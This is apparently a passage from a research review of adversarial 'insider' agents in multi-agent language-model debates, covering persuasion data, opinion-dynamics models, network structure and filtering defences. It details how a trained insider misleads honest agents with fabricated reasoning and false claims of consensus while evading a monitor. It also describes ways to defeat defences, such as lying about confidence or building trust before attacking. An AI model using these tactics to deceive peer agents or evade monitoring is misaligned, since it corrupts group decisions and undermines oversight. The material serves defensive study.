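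An agent can also show confidence by never backing down. *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis* describes three honest models that diagnosed plant diseases from photographs. Grok-4.20 changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases and was among the least accurate, yet another model cited Grok's reasoning for 324 of its own changes of verdict. This resembles the consensus agent that pulls everyone else to its own value by refusing to average. The resemblance is loose because stated reasons can be unreliable and Grok's arguments may have been persuasive in themselves.

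The number of agents on each side has a large effect on which answer an agent gives. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o agents four peers and varied how many of them had the right answer. The agents were right in 5.6% of cases with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A lone insider starts outnumbered if its peers know the answer, so it needs another way to win its first convert. After that, having more agents on its side starts to help it persuade the rest.

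An agent's influence also depends on what the other agents know about it. Batra and colleagues labelled the same message as coming from a professor or a member of the public, with a strong or poor record on similar questions. A strong record instead of a poor one multiplied the odds that a model gave the peer's answer by 1.8 to 6.7, depending on the model. The professor label multiplied those odds by at most 2.2 and had almost no effect in two of the three models. A system that shows its agents' track records therefore gives an insider a reason to answer honestly for a while before it attacks.

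### Errors that debate causes without an insider

Honest agents also mislead one another. Batra and colleagues had three honest agents either debate or reconsider alone for the same number of rounds. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate increased the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B, 3.6 for the Gemma model and 7.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. Debate raised accuracy over an immediate vote by only about one point for Qwen and Gemma, and the gain for Llama was too small to distinguish from zero.

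Debate tends to entrench whatever answer is ahead at the start. Among groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended in full agreement, 73% to 83% settled on the answer that two agents had started with. To measure how much independent judgement is left, Batra and colleagues calculate

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the agents' being right. If the agents make their mistakes independently, *ρ* is 0 and the group is worth three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, *ρ* is 1 and the group is worth one. On questions that had divided the agents at first, twelve rounds of debate left the equivalent of 1.02 to 1.07 voters. Agents that reconsidered alone were still worth 1.70 to 2.10.

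An agent may change its answer even when no other agent has persuaded it. Hao and colleagues asked five GPT-4o agents to reconsider questions on which they had disagreed, without showing them any other answers. The agents changed 37% of their answers, and almost a quarter of those changes were from right to wrong. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the other agents' full reasoning changed the majority's answer from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107.

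*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) shows how to account for these errors. The researchers had agents debate hard mathematics problems for five rounds. Among the problems that every honest agent had solved at the start, they counted those that at least one honest agent got wrong by the end. With three honest copies of Llama-3.1-70B, this happened on 13.6% of the problems. When one of the three was an insider, it happened on 30.8%. The insider is therefore responsible for about 17 of the 31 percentage points. It may be responsible for slightly more, because its group had only two honest agents that could go wrong, rather than three.

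### From prompted insiders to trained ones

In the early experiments, researchers told one agent to argue for a wrong answer. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that this lowered the other agents' individual accuracy by up to 30%. Adding agents or rounds helped little. The paper also identifies persuasiveness as a skill that matters for such attacks and that researchers had seldom measured in language models.

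In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found that overall accuracy fell by 10% to 40% and agreement on wrong answers rose by over 30%. They also found that an insider can become more persuasive by using two common methods for improving a model's answers, which are writing several drafts and sending the best, and looking up documents to use as support. The documents made flawed arguments more credible even when the search results were poor.

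*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for measuring how well language models persuade one another and how easily they are persuaded. In 2026, Bozdag and a partly different team used reinforcement learning to train a persuader called P-RL. It learned to persuade one listener, whereas an insider in a debate has to persuade a group.

Ju and colleagues trained their insider for that purpose. It learned from records of earlier debates to predict how the honest agents would respond to a message, and practised on simulated copies of them. In the tests, it wrote eight drafts of each message and sent the one it predicted would sway the others most. The insider had 4 billion parameters, while the honest agents were copies of Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion.

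The test used 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on many subjects. For each question, Ju and colleagues randomly chose a wrong option as the insider's target, and they ran every debate three times. They also recreated earlier attacks using small models. After each debate, a monitor read the transcript and tried to identify the insider.

| Insider | Honest agents' accuracy | Monitor names the insider | Target wins and insider goes unidentified |
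|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | – | – |
| Method of Amayuelas and colleagues | 57.8% | 27.1% | 33.5% |
| Method of Kraidia and colleagues | 56.4% | 30.0% | 34.5% |
| P-RL | 42.8% | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Trained by Ju and colleagues | 25.4% | 13.0% | 68.5% |

The last row is strong evidence of redirection. A majority of the honest agents chose the right answer in 25.6% of the debates, so the group failed in 74.4%. The option assigned to the insider won in at least 68.5% of the debates, or more than nine in ten of the failures.

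The drop in accuracy also depends heavily on what the insider writes. An untrained model with the same instructions and targets lowered accuracy only to 61.0%. The trained insider declared the same wrong answers but lowered accuracy to 25.4%, so the difference comes from the text of the messages. Training accounted for most of this further drop, and choosing among drafts accounted for the last 6.5 points.

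Ju and colleagues describe three tactics that the insider learned, which correspond to the three causes of persuasion. The insider presents reasoning that appears to lead to its target answer, states firmly that this answer is correct, and claims that the group already agrees. The experiment does not measure how much each tactic contributes.

The table overstates the newer insider's advantage over P-RL, because P-RL had trained on a different kind of question, about common misconceptions. On 50 unseen questions of that kind, the two were about equally effective when both could choose among drafts. On medical exam questions, which neither had trained on, honest accuracy fell from 84.0% to 45.3% with P-RL and to 33.7% with the newer insider.

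The monitor was another copy of Qwen3.5-9B, and it could name one agent or none. It accused an agent in 20.5% of the debates that had no insider. If one debate in ten had an insider like this one, the monitor would make at least fourteen false accusations for every correct one. The monitor did much better against P-RL. Longer messages don't explain the difference, since the monitor caught P-RL slightly more often when its messages were short. The newer insider was not rewarded during training for avoiding the monitor, so an insider trained to avoid it might be even harder to catch.

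### Larger models and open-ended questions

This test favoured the insider because one of the three honest agents had instructions to be "extremely suggestible" and to prefer answers that others argued for. That made one of the two votes the insider needed easier to get. But the suggestible agent can't explain the whole result. Even if it had been wrong in every debate, the other two honest agents must have averaged no more than 38% accuracy for the overall figure to fall to 25.4%.

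The insider had also seen the honest agents' instructions, and its training required about 3,000 recorded debates and nearly as many live ones. A long-standing member of a group might have such records, but a newcomer would not. When Ju and colleagues reworded the honest agents' instructions without retraining the insider, the honest agents' accuracy was still only 28% to 29%. On four new sets of questions, the insider cut accuracy by 38 to 53 percentage points.

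They did not try the debate attack on any other honest model. They did so only in the game where agents try to meet at one point, and the results varied widely. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the honest agents met in 95.5% of games without the insider and 20.7% with it. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rate fell only from 94.1% to 75.3%, and reinforcement learning gave the insider no advantage. (The attack also depended on whom the insider could reach, and one of the defences they tried largely removed it.)

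Nilayam and colleagues tested a larger model, GPT-4.1, on problems with written rather than multiple-choice answers. On mathematics, an insider running on the same model had almost no effect. The share of initially solved problems that an honest agent later got wrong was 8.7% without the insider and 9.1% with it. The insider misled the group in some debates, but in others it kept the honest agents from abandoning a correct answer. On university-level science problems, the share rose from 0.4% without the insider to 7.3% with it.

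These insiders were given only a prompt, so the results are weak evidence about how GPT-4.1 would fare against a trained insider. A capable insider can do far more damage to a weaker group. When Nilayam and colleagues put an insider running on the larger model gpt-oss-120b among Llama-3.1-70B agents, the honest agents ended with 22% accuracy on the mathematics problems, compared with 42% for three honest Llama agents.

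*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models, and models built to reason before they answer, are harder to persuade, though they can still give way. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by about half, from 55.9% to 27.3%, after three misleading messages. GPT-4o was talking only to the persuader in that test, and a debate may be safer because other agents can defend the right answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are well behind the leading models of late 2026, and none of these results shows how those newer models would respond to a trained insider.

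A large group may offer less protection when the agents can't check what the insider tells them. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), GPT-4.1 agents discussed news stories. Each honest agent had only part of the true evidence, and one malicious agent received false information as its evidence. After the discussion, 58.9% of the group's final texts contained some of that misinformation, and 37.4% of the honest agents repeated it in their own conclusions. Yet GPT-4.1 identified every false item when it could read the full article.

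After three rounds, the group had kept only 46.5% of the critical facts even without the malicious agent, and 19.3% with it.

*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that had to work out what happened in a story from evidence divided among them. Most of the agents chose the true account in 72.5% of 360 runs without a deceiver, but in only 14.2% with one. Some agents adopted the false account and others became unsure, so the deceiver both redirected and disrupted the group. Part of the drop may come from having one fewer honest witness.

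Small details of a system can also change the outcome. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* studies a team leader with a misleading adviser. Whether the leader accepted the wrong solution depended on the wording of its instructions, the task, the number and order of the agents, and even what they were called.

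## Group membership and communication links in deliberation

In consensus learning, one agent that never updates can pull all the others to its value, because repeated averaging erases their starting values. Agents in a debate, however, can usually still see their first answers and may keep returning to them. In 1990, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a model of people who do this, and researchers now apply it to groups of language models.

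### Averaging with an attachment to a first opinion

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, agent *i* updates its opinion as

$$x_i(t+1) = \gamma_i\,x_i(0) + (1-\gamma_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here *x*(0) is the agent's first opinion, and *γ* is its attachment to that opinion, between 0 and 1. The weights *w* apply to everyone's current opinions, including the agent's own, and add up to 1. The agent adopts the weighted average of current opinions when *γ* is 0 and never changes its opinion when *γ* is 1.

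Suppose three honest agents start at 0, an insider stays at 1, and the honest agents give all four opinions equal weight. The numbers can stand for the probability that an agent gives to the insider's answer. With an attachment of 0.2, the honest agents move to 0.2 in the first round, 0.32 in the second and 0.39 in the third. They come to rest where

$$x = 0.8 \times \frac{3x + 1}{4}$$

which gives 0.5. With an attachment of 0.5 they settle at 0.2, and with none they go all the way to 1. If there are only two possible answers and agents vote for the likelier one, any attachment above 0.2 is enough to save the vote.

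Attachment also makes the size of the group matter. Without it, the honest agents end up at the insider's position no matter how many of them there are. With an attachment of 0.2 and equal weights, they settle at 0.33 in a group of eight and at 0.04 in a group of 100. But a larger group weakens the insider only if the new members take attention away from it. If every honest agent keeps giving the insider a quarter of its attention, because the insider writes well or talks a lot, the honest agents end up at 0.5 in a group of any size.

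Attachment has a drawback, because the formula doesn't account for who is right. If the fourth agent is honest and the only one with the correct answer, the other three resist it as strongly as they would a dishonest one.

### How well the model fits language models

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, compared the formula with debates between copies of six language models. The agents discussed 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about choosing a software tool, reporting a probability for every option in each of ten rounds. The researchers did not show the agents the formula, but fitted its attachments and weights to each debate afterwards.

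The fitted formula accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in the reported probabilities, depending on the language model and the task. When the researchers fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, it accounted for 77% to 97%. The fit was worst for the smallest model, Ministral-3-14B.

The prediction test is easier than it sounds because opinions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no further change might also have scored well. The weights also come from past debates, so an operator can't use them to predict how much attention a new and more persuasive insider would get.

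The formula suggests defending the group by adding honest agents, making them more attached to their first opinions, or giving the insider less weight. Abedini and colleagues found some support for each defence. Going from four agents to eight generally made the insider less successful. Telling the honest agents to be more stubborn and persuasive helped them in most models, but made little difference with Ministral.

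Giving the insider less weight is harder because the operator has to know which agent to distrust. The researchers scored every agent on ten questions with known answers, printed the scores next to the agents' messages and told the agents to follow their most trusted peers. The table shows how often honest agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one on questions the group got right without an insider.

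| Model | No defence | Scored once | Scored once, insider answers the test honestly | Same insider, scores updated later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

An insider that earned a good score before attacking did far more damage than it could have done without scores, because the other agents had instructions to believe it. Rechecking the agents on a random fifth of later questions undid much of this damage, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence. These results are for a worst case in which the insider knew when it was being tested.

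### The insider's position

In a star network, one central agent talks to all the others, and they talk only to it. An insider at the centre is the only agent the others hear, while an insider at the edge can reach the others only through an honest central agent, which mixes the insider's opinion with everyone else's.

The middle column of the table below continues the four-agent example. The honest agents have an attachment of 0.2 and give equal weight to themselves and each neighbour. The last column gives Abedini and colleagues' results for six agents, averaged over all their models. The two columns measure different things, so only the order of their values is comparable.

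| Network | Honest agents' average opinion in the example | Right answers turned wrong in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Star, insider at the centre | 0.67 | 65% |
| Everyone linked | 0.50 | 33% |
| Star, insider at the edge | 0.29 | 24% |

Abedini and colleagues prove that this order holds in the model for any group of three or more, if the honest agents are equally open to influence. The experiments count every wrong answer, including those the insider didn't argue for, so they are better evidence of harm than of redirection.

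In the game where agents try to meet at one point on a line, Ju and colleagues placed their trained insider in six networks with five honest agents. For comparison, they ran each network with a neutral honest agent in the insider's place.

| Insider's place | Honest agents it reaches | Met without the insider | Met with the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | 5 | 38.4% | 17.7% |
| Centre of a star | 5 | 24.1% | 1.8% |
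| Ring | 2 | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| Middle of a chain | 2 | 12.9% | 2.5% |
| End of a chain | 1 | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Edge of a star | 1 | 80.4% | 88.1% |

The insider lowered the meeting rate by 21 or 22 percentage points when it reached every agent, by 9 or 10 when it reached two agents, and not at all when it reached one. Ju and colleagues conclude that the insider needs direct contact with the agents it is trying to influence.

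Counting prevented meetings understates the effect of an insider with two links. Agents on a ring or a chain rarely met even without an insider, but the insider prevented more than 80% of the meetings that would have happened, compared with about half in the fully linked group. The results for the end of the chain are very weak evidence, because the honest agents there almost never met even without an insider.

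The result at the edge of the star network is therefore the only good evidence that one link is too few. The central agent there was honest and stubborn, and the others could gather around it. A central insider whose goal was to bring the group to a particular point might succeed just by standing there. Ju and colleagues' insider aimed only to keep the others apart. It had also trained in a fully linked group of four, and might do better with practice in the other networks.

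Adding honest agents didn't reliably help in this game. With four to eight of them, all linked, the insider lowered the share of games in which they met within 20 rounds by 24 to 33 percentage points, with no steady trend as the group grew. All the honest agents have to meet, so the insider only needs to hold one of them back, whereas in a vote it has to win over a majority. Even after 50 rounds, 62% to 66% of the games with an insider had failed, compared with 36% to 48% of those without one.

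### Judges, equals and assembly lines

Many working systems give their agents different jobs. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared six such systems, two each with a linear, flat or hierarchical structure. In a linear system, each agent hands its work to the next. In a flat system, the agents talk as equals. In a hierarchical system, a higher-level agent, such as the judge of a debate, sees the work of several others.

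Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. Across programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts, performance fell by an average of 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. The paper's conclusion instead gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical systems under the two methods. The researchers think the hierarchical systems did best because the higher-level agent can compare several answers to the same task.

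This is compatible with the finding that a star is most vulnerable at its centre, because the main tests corrupted only workers. No test corrupted the judge, so the 5.5% doesn't measure the effect of an insider in that job. In two of the other systems, the researchers also corrupted an agent that hands out tasks, and the programming score was lower than with a faulty worker: 25.3 compared with 29.3 in one system, and 22.0 compared with 26.8 in the other. The ranking is also uncertain, because the six systems differ in much more than their structure. The faulty agents only made mistakes, so the study measures disruption.

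Group structures ranked differently under accidental faults. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or damaged messages between agents in 15,882 runs. Flat groups completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential groups and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. Almost all of this advantage came from faults in the last step, where an agent passes its evidence to a final checker. In a flat group, the checker could often get the same evidence another way.

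The two studies disagree about hierarchies, but both suggest that a group copes with one bad contribution if whoever makes the final decision has another source for the same information. A hierarchical design doesn't guarantee a second source, and having one doesn't help if the decision-maker is the insider.

### Does a mixed group resist better?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a different model might catch errors that the copies miss. But the different model could also be the insider, or be easier to mislead than the copy it replaces.

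Nilayam and colleagues began with three copies of one model and replaced one copy with a different model, which was either honest or instructed to argue for a wrong answer. The replacement was gpt-oss-120b in the first two groups below and a small Gemma model in the third. The table gives the original members' accuracy after five rounds.

| Original members and task | Three copies | Honest newcomer | Hostile newcomer |
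|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 41.8% | 71.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 74.8% | 81.4% | 74.5% |
| Llama with 1 billion parameters, school mathematics | 40.1% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

The honest newcomer helped every group, and helped the larger Llama most. With three copies of the model, 89% of the changes that Llama agents made to their answers in the first round of discussion ended in a wrong answer. With an honest newcomer, they changed their answers more than three times as often, and only 35% of the changes ended in a wrong answer. With a hostile newcomer, they changed their answers just as often, but 90% of the changes ended in a wrong answer.

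An operator who adds an outside model may not know whether it is honest or hostile. Nilayam and colleagues calculate a break-even point by dividing the gain from an honest newcomer by the sum of that gain and the loss from a hostile one. They conclude that adding a newcomer is worthwhile unless the chance that it is hostile exceeds 98% for the first group, 88% for the second and 77% for the third.

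Those figures are too optimistic because they measure gains and losses by the share of changes that end badly. Among the larger Llamas that share was already 89%, so a hostile newcomer could hardly raise it, even though the newcomer halved their final accuracy. When the same formula uses final accuracy instead, the break-even points are 59%, 96% and 34%. For the smallest models, about a one-in-three chance that the newcomer is hostile cancels the expected benefit.

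The researchers also tested groups in which the insider and the two honest agents were copies of the same model. When they replaced one honest copy with an honest gpt-oss-120b, the share of initially solved problems that an honest agent later got wrong fell from 30.8% to 6.1% for the larger Llama. For GPT-4.1, it fell from 9.1% to 5.4% on mathematics and from 7.3% to 2.6% on science. These figures include gpt-oss-120b's own answers, so some of the improvement may come from counting a stronger model in place of a weaker one.

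In both groups where the model sizes are public, the newcomer was larger than the model it joined, so it's unclear how much of the protection comes from variety and how much from ability. No group received a better model from the same family or an equally good one from a different family, which would have separated the two explanations.

A newcomer that gives in easily would be a weak point. In the four-agent example, three honest agents with an attachment of 0.5 settle at 0.2. If one of them has no attachment, it ends at 0.5 and the other two at 0.25. The weak member barely moves the others, but its own vote is in doubt, and in a vote among three the insider needs only two of the votes. A firm member affects the others more. If none of the three has any attachment, they all end at 1, but if one of them refuses to move from 0, the other two stop at 0.5.

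Models differ greatly in how easily an insider can mislead them. With no defence, insiders turned 49% of right answers wrong among Ministral agents and 9% among GPT-OSS agents. An operator can run this test on a model before admitting it to the group, and the result is more informative than knowing whether the model comes from a different company.

### When one insider is too few

Agents that choose between fixed options can be much harder to move than agents that average their opinions. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) found this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, using a simple naming game. Agents meet in random pairs, and each picks one of two letters. Both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last few meetings and doesn't know that it belongs to a larger group.

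The researchers started with groups in which everyone used the same letter, then introduced committed agents that always chose the other letter. They counted the old convention as overturned once 95% of recent meetings ended in a match. For most of the models, this had to happen within 30 rounds.

The share of committed agents needed ranged from 2% for Llama-3-70B (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama-2-70B (16 agents out of 24). Llama-3.1-70B agents abandoned one of the two letters even when no agents were committed. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

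The threshold also depends on which letter the group is using. Each model has a "strong" letter, which groups starting from scratch tend to settle on and which takes more committed agents to overturn. Testing agents one at a time doesn't reveal this. Llama-3.1-70B agents with no memory chose the letters Q and M about equally often. But after two failed meetings in which they had played M and then Q, they chose M 85% of the time. When they had played Q and then M instead, they chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this add up as agents keep meeting.

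A tester could easily misread such a group. If the insider promotes the strong letter, the group may switch to it without the insider's help, so the tester needs runs with no insider for both letters. An insider that fails with the weak letter might still succeed with the strong one.

A lone insider often fails in this game because its influence doesn't accumulate. In a group of 24, an honest agent meets the insider about once in 23 meetings. If the agent remembers its last five meetings, there is less than a 2% chance that two or more of them were with the insider. One failure among four successes usually doesn't change the agent's choice, and later successes soon replace the failure in its memory.

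These thresholds are a poor guide to how many insiders a debate can withstand. The choice of letter had no right answer, each group consisted of copies of one model, and the committed agents could only repeat their choice. In a debate, the insider can give reasons, and everyone may read them in every round.

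## Defending a deliberating group: filters, supervisors and training

An operator can protect a group of debating models by hiding some messages from them, by removing a suspicious member before the discussion starts, or by training the honest members to resist. Methods that hide messages differ mainly in who decides which ones are bad, and an insider can try to mislead whoever decides.

### Filtering by numbers alone

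When the messages are numbers, a program can discard the extremes without judging anyone's reasons. Anand and Pappas tested this in their game, where fifteen honest copies of a small Llama model try to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. If there are B Byzantine agents, the program hides the B highest and B lowest proposals in each round. Each agent then picks its next number based on the remaining proposals. It doesn't have to average them, so the proofs about local filtering in consensus learning don't cover this case.

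Without the filter, agreement became rarer as Byzantine agents joined. With it, the honest agents agreed in nearly all runs, even when Byzantine agents made up more than a third of the group. The operator doesn't need to know exactly how many agents are Byzantine. When the program always hid six proposals at each end, every run with zero, two or four Byzantine agents ended in agreement, compared with 60%, 30% and 20% without a filter (ten runs per setting). With no Byzantine agents, hiding twelve proposals leaves each agent with only the middle two or three numbers, so the filter probably helps honest agents agree by giving them less to choose from.

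The Byzantine agents in this test were easy to filter out because their instructions were to push towards the ends of the range and did not mention the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an adversary could evade it by proposing values inside the honest range. If the honest proposals run from 10 to 40 and a lone insider wants 35, it can keep proposing 35, and the program will hide the honest 10 and 40 instead. The game also has no right answer. In a group estimating a real quantity, the same filter could help the agents agree on a shared mistake.

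Multiple-choice answers have no highest or lowest value, so Ju and colleagues adapted W-MSR, the filter from consensus learning, to discard unpopular answers. Each honest agent in their debates has three neighbours, and the program hides the dissenting reply with the least support. If all three honest agents think there are 595 gems in the chest and the insider argues for 560, none of them sees the insider's argument. The protection weakens if one honest agent arrives at 560 by itself. Each of the other two then has two neighbours favouring 560 and one favouring 595, so the insider's answer is no longer the least popular.

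### Relying on the sender's confidence

Counting answers ignores how confident each agent is. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called CP-WBFT that gives confident agents more influence. Each agent first adopts the answer of a more confident neighbour. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

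This rule lets one expert outvote six novices. In an example from the paper, six agents calculate that a fairground visitor saves $18, with a confidence of 0.005 each, and one agent calculates $6, with a confidence of 0.656. The group correctly answers $6. But an insider can also outvote everyone by lying about its confidence. If three honest agents answer 595 with a confidence of 0.9, and an insider answers 560 and claims a confidence of 1, all three adopt 560.

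Zheng and colleagues measured confidence either by asking the agent for a number or by training a small classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether its answer was right. They then tested fully linked groups of seven in which six agents were nominally Byzantine. With the classifier, average accuracy rose from 14.3% to 100% on both mathematics and safety questions. With self-reported confidence, it rose from 70% to 90% on mathematics but only from 26% to 30% on safety.

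Each test used just ten questions, which the researchers picked because strong models did well on them and weak models did badly. The Byzantine agents were weaker models that made mistakes but did not lie about their confidence, so the results show how the method handles honest errors and don't show how it would handle a lying insider. The classifier is harder to fool, but it needs access to every agent's internal state, including the insider's.

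### Letting each receiver judge

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, ignore whatever confidence the senders claim. In their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent does its own scoring:

1. It answers the question alone and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends its answer to its neighbours.
3. It scores each neighbour's answer using the same instructions.
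4. It finds the answers that scored below its own and discards the F lowest of them, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and writes a new answer. Its instructions are to prefer high-scoring answers but to keep its own if it believes that one is correct.

The agent then scores its new answer and repeats steps 2 to 5. Suppose F is 1, and an agent scores its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. It discards only the answer scored 0.3. If the answer scored 0.9 came from an insider, it stays and gets the most weight.

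SAC discards answers only from the bottom of the ranking, while W-MSR discards values from both ends, so SAC can work on a sparser network. Lee and colleagues require the network to be (F + 1)-robust, which ensures that filtering leaves every agent with at least one neighbour and doesn't split the group. They also prove that if a reliable agent has at most F bad neighbours, every answer it keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score it gives to any reliable agent's answer. This guarantee is about scores, so its usefulness depends on how well the agent judges answers. Scoring also adds model calls, with seven agents and six rounds taking 91, compared with 49 if the agents only answered and revised.

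Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT in groups containing four strong models, two weak ones and an adversary that always reported a confidence of 1. The table shows average accuracy before and after six rounds in a fully linked group. The averages include the adversary, which was seldom right.

| Questions | Strong and weak models | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5, GPT-4o | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
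| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| 500 mathematics problems | Two small Qwen models | 56.6% → 45.5% | 55.7% → 62.1% |
| Five commonsense collections | Two small Qwen models | 46.7% → 34.7% | 46.9% → 48.9% |

In the first test, the honest agents alone ended at about 17% accuracy with CP-WBFT and 81% with SAC. That test had only 30 questions, and on the larger sets CP-WBFT lowered the groups' accuracy by 11 or 12 points. But a much stronger model also had a large drop. Four copies of GPT-5.6-sol each solved every problem from a 2025 mathematics tournament when working alone. With three adversaries in the group, their accuracy fell to 10% under CP-WBFT and 93% under SAC.

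The adversary in these tests sent a weak model's stored answer to an unrelated question and never tried to persuade anyone. When the honest agents revised, they were instructed to give an answer in a fixed format with no argument attached. The tests are good evidence that SAC stops an insider from getting a bad answer accepted by claiming to be certain, but weak evidence about an insider that argues well.

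### The same filters against a trained persuader

Ju and colleagues ran the missing test by giving the honest agents one defence at a time and exposing them to the trained insider that had reversed most of the majorities in undefended debates.

| Defence | What decides which replies an agent reads | Honest accuracy, no attack | Honest accuracy, with the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.9% | 25.4% |
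| CP-WBFT | The sender's measured confidence | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| SAC | A model's score for each reply | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| W-MSR | The number of agents that give the answer | 68.4% | 46.1% |

The filters barely reduced accuracy when nobody attacked, but even the best of them recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the insider.

Ju and colleagues calculated each agent's confidence from the probability that its model gave to the option it declared, so this time the insider could not beat CP-WBFT by lying about its confidence. Each honest agent then hid every neighbour less confident than itself. The insider usually looked unsure because a program had fixed its answer in advance. But an unsure honest agent hides hardly anyone, and unsure agents are probably the easiest to persuade. Once such an agent switches, it passes on the false answer with its own level of confidence.

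W-MSR may have done best because it counts answers without weighing arguments, so persuasive writing doesn't help the insider's message pass the filter. An insider that knew about the filter could do better than this one, which had trained only against undefended agents. If its goal allowed more than one wrong answer, it could promote the one that honest agents were already most likely to give. Ju and colleagues report only accuracy for the defended groups, so it is unclear how often the group chose the insider's answer rather than another wrong one.

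The defences had larger side effects in the game where agents try to meet at one point. With no insider, CP-WBFT raised the share of games in which the honest agents met from 45.8% to 71.5%, while SAC lowered it to 25.1%. With the trained insider, the share was about 14% under CP-WBFT, SAC or no defence, and 23.3% under W-MSR. An operator who tested CP-WBFT only on honest agents would not have discovered that it gave no protection against this insider.

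W-MSR also seems to help honest agents agree, whether or not it catches an insider. When the insider chose positions at random, the filtered group met in 66.1% of games, more often than an unfiltered group with no insider.

### Why a persuaded agent is a poor judge

An agent scores an argument using the same understanding of the problem that it uses to answer. The agent that accepted 12 as the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would presumably have given the insider's calculation a high score.

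Suppose an insider's arguments would convince an agent on 60 questions out of 100, and the agent's scoring wrongly lets the arguments through on 60. If the two errors were unrelated, the agent would both read and believe the false argument on about 36 questions. If they occur on the same 60 questions, the filter prevents none of the harm. Such overlap would explain why SAC did so much worse against a persuader than against an irrelevant answer, though Ju and colleagues did not measure how often the two errors occurred on the same questions.

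The way SAC asks for scores may add to the problem. Lee and colleagues' instructions tell the agent to solve the problem step by step before judging, but also to reply with a single number. A model that doesn't reason privately before it replies has nowhere to write out those steps. Similarly, one of the judges that Blagoev and colleagues tested on shared training data let through far more planted phrases when it gave only a verdict than when it explained itself first. A scorer should be harder to mislead if it solves the problem in writing before seeing another agent's answer, but the published SAC instructions show it that answer from the start.

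Lee and colleagues warn that scoring can also fail when an overconfident agent gives low scores to correct answers from reliable neighbours, discards those answers and stays wrong.

### A panel of evaluators

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which some agents answer and others judge. The workers never read one another's answers, so an insider among them cannot persuade the rest. A panel of evaluators scores every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or contains faulty logic. For each answer, the system combines the evaluators' lists of scores using the geometric median, as some federated servers do with updates. It then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

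Jo tested this on one question with nine honest workers and a malicious one. Jo simulated malicious workers by inserting advertisements into their answers and changing numbers at random. Eight honest evaluators scored the answers alongside a growing number of dishonest ones, which gave the malicious answer full marks and every other answer zero. The system chose an honest worker's answer with up to six dishonest evaluators. With seven, it chose the malicious answer, although most of the evaluators were still honest.

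A minority could win because the honest evaluators disagreed. Their total scores for one correct answer ranged from 19 to 100, while the dishonest evaluators gave identical marks. When honest scores vary widely across several criteria, the geometric median can fall outside their range, whereas the ordinary median of a single number stays within it as long as most evaluators are honest. On the total scores that Jo lists for this question, an ordinary median would have given two correct answers 66 each and the malicious one 39, even with seven dishonest evaluators.

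Changing the formula would not correct poor judgement by the evaluators, though. With eight honest evaluators and one dishonest one, the panel gave a wrong answer 83.0 and a correct one 55.6. Jo also points out that the malicious answer contained clear signs of tampering, so the honest evaluators gave it low scores. A well-argued false answer might score much higher, because the insider's text still reaches every evaluator.

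### Training the honest agents to hold their answers

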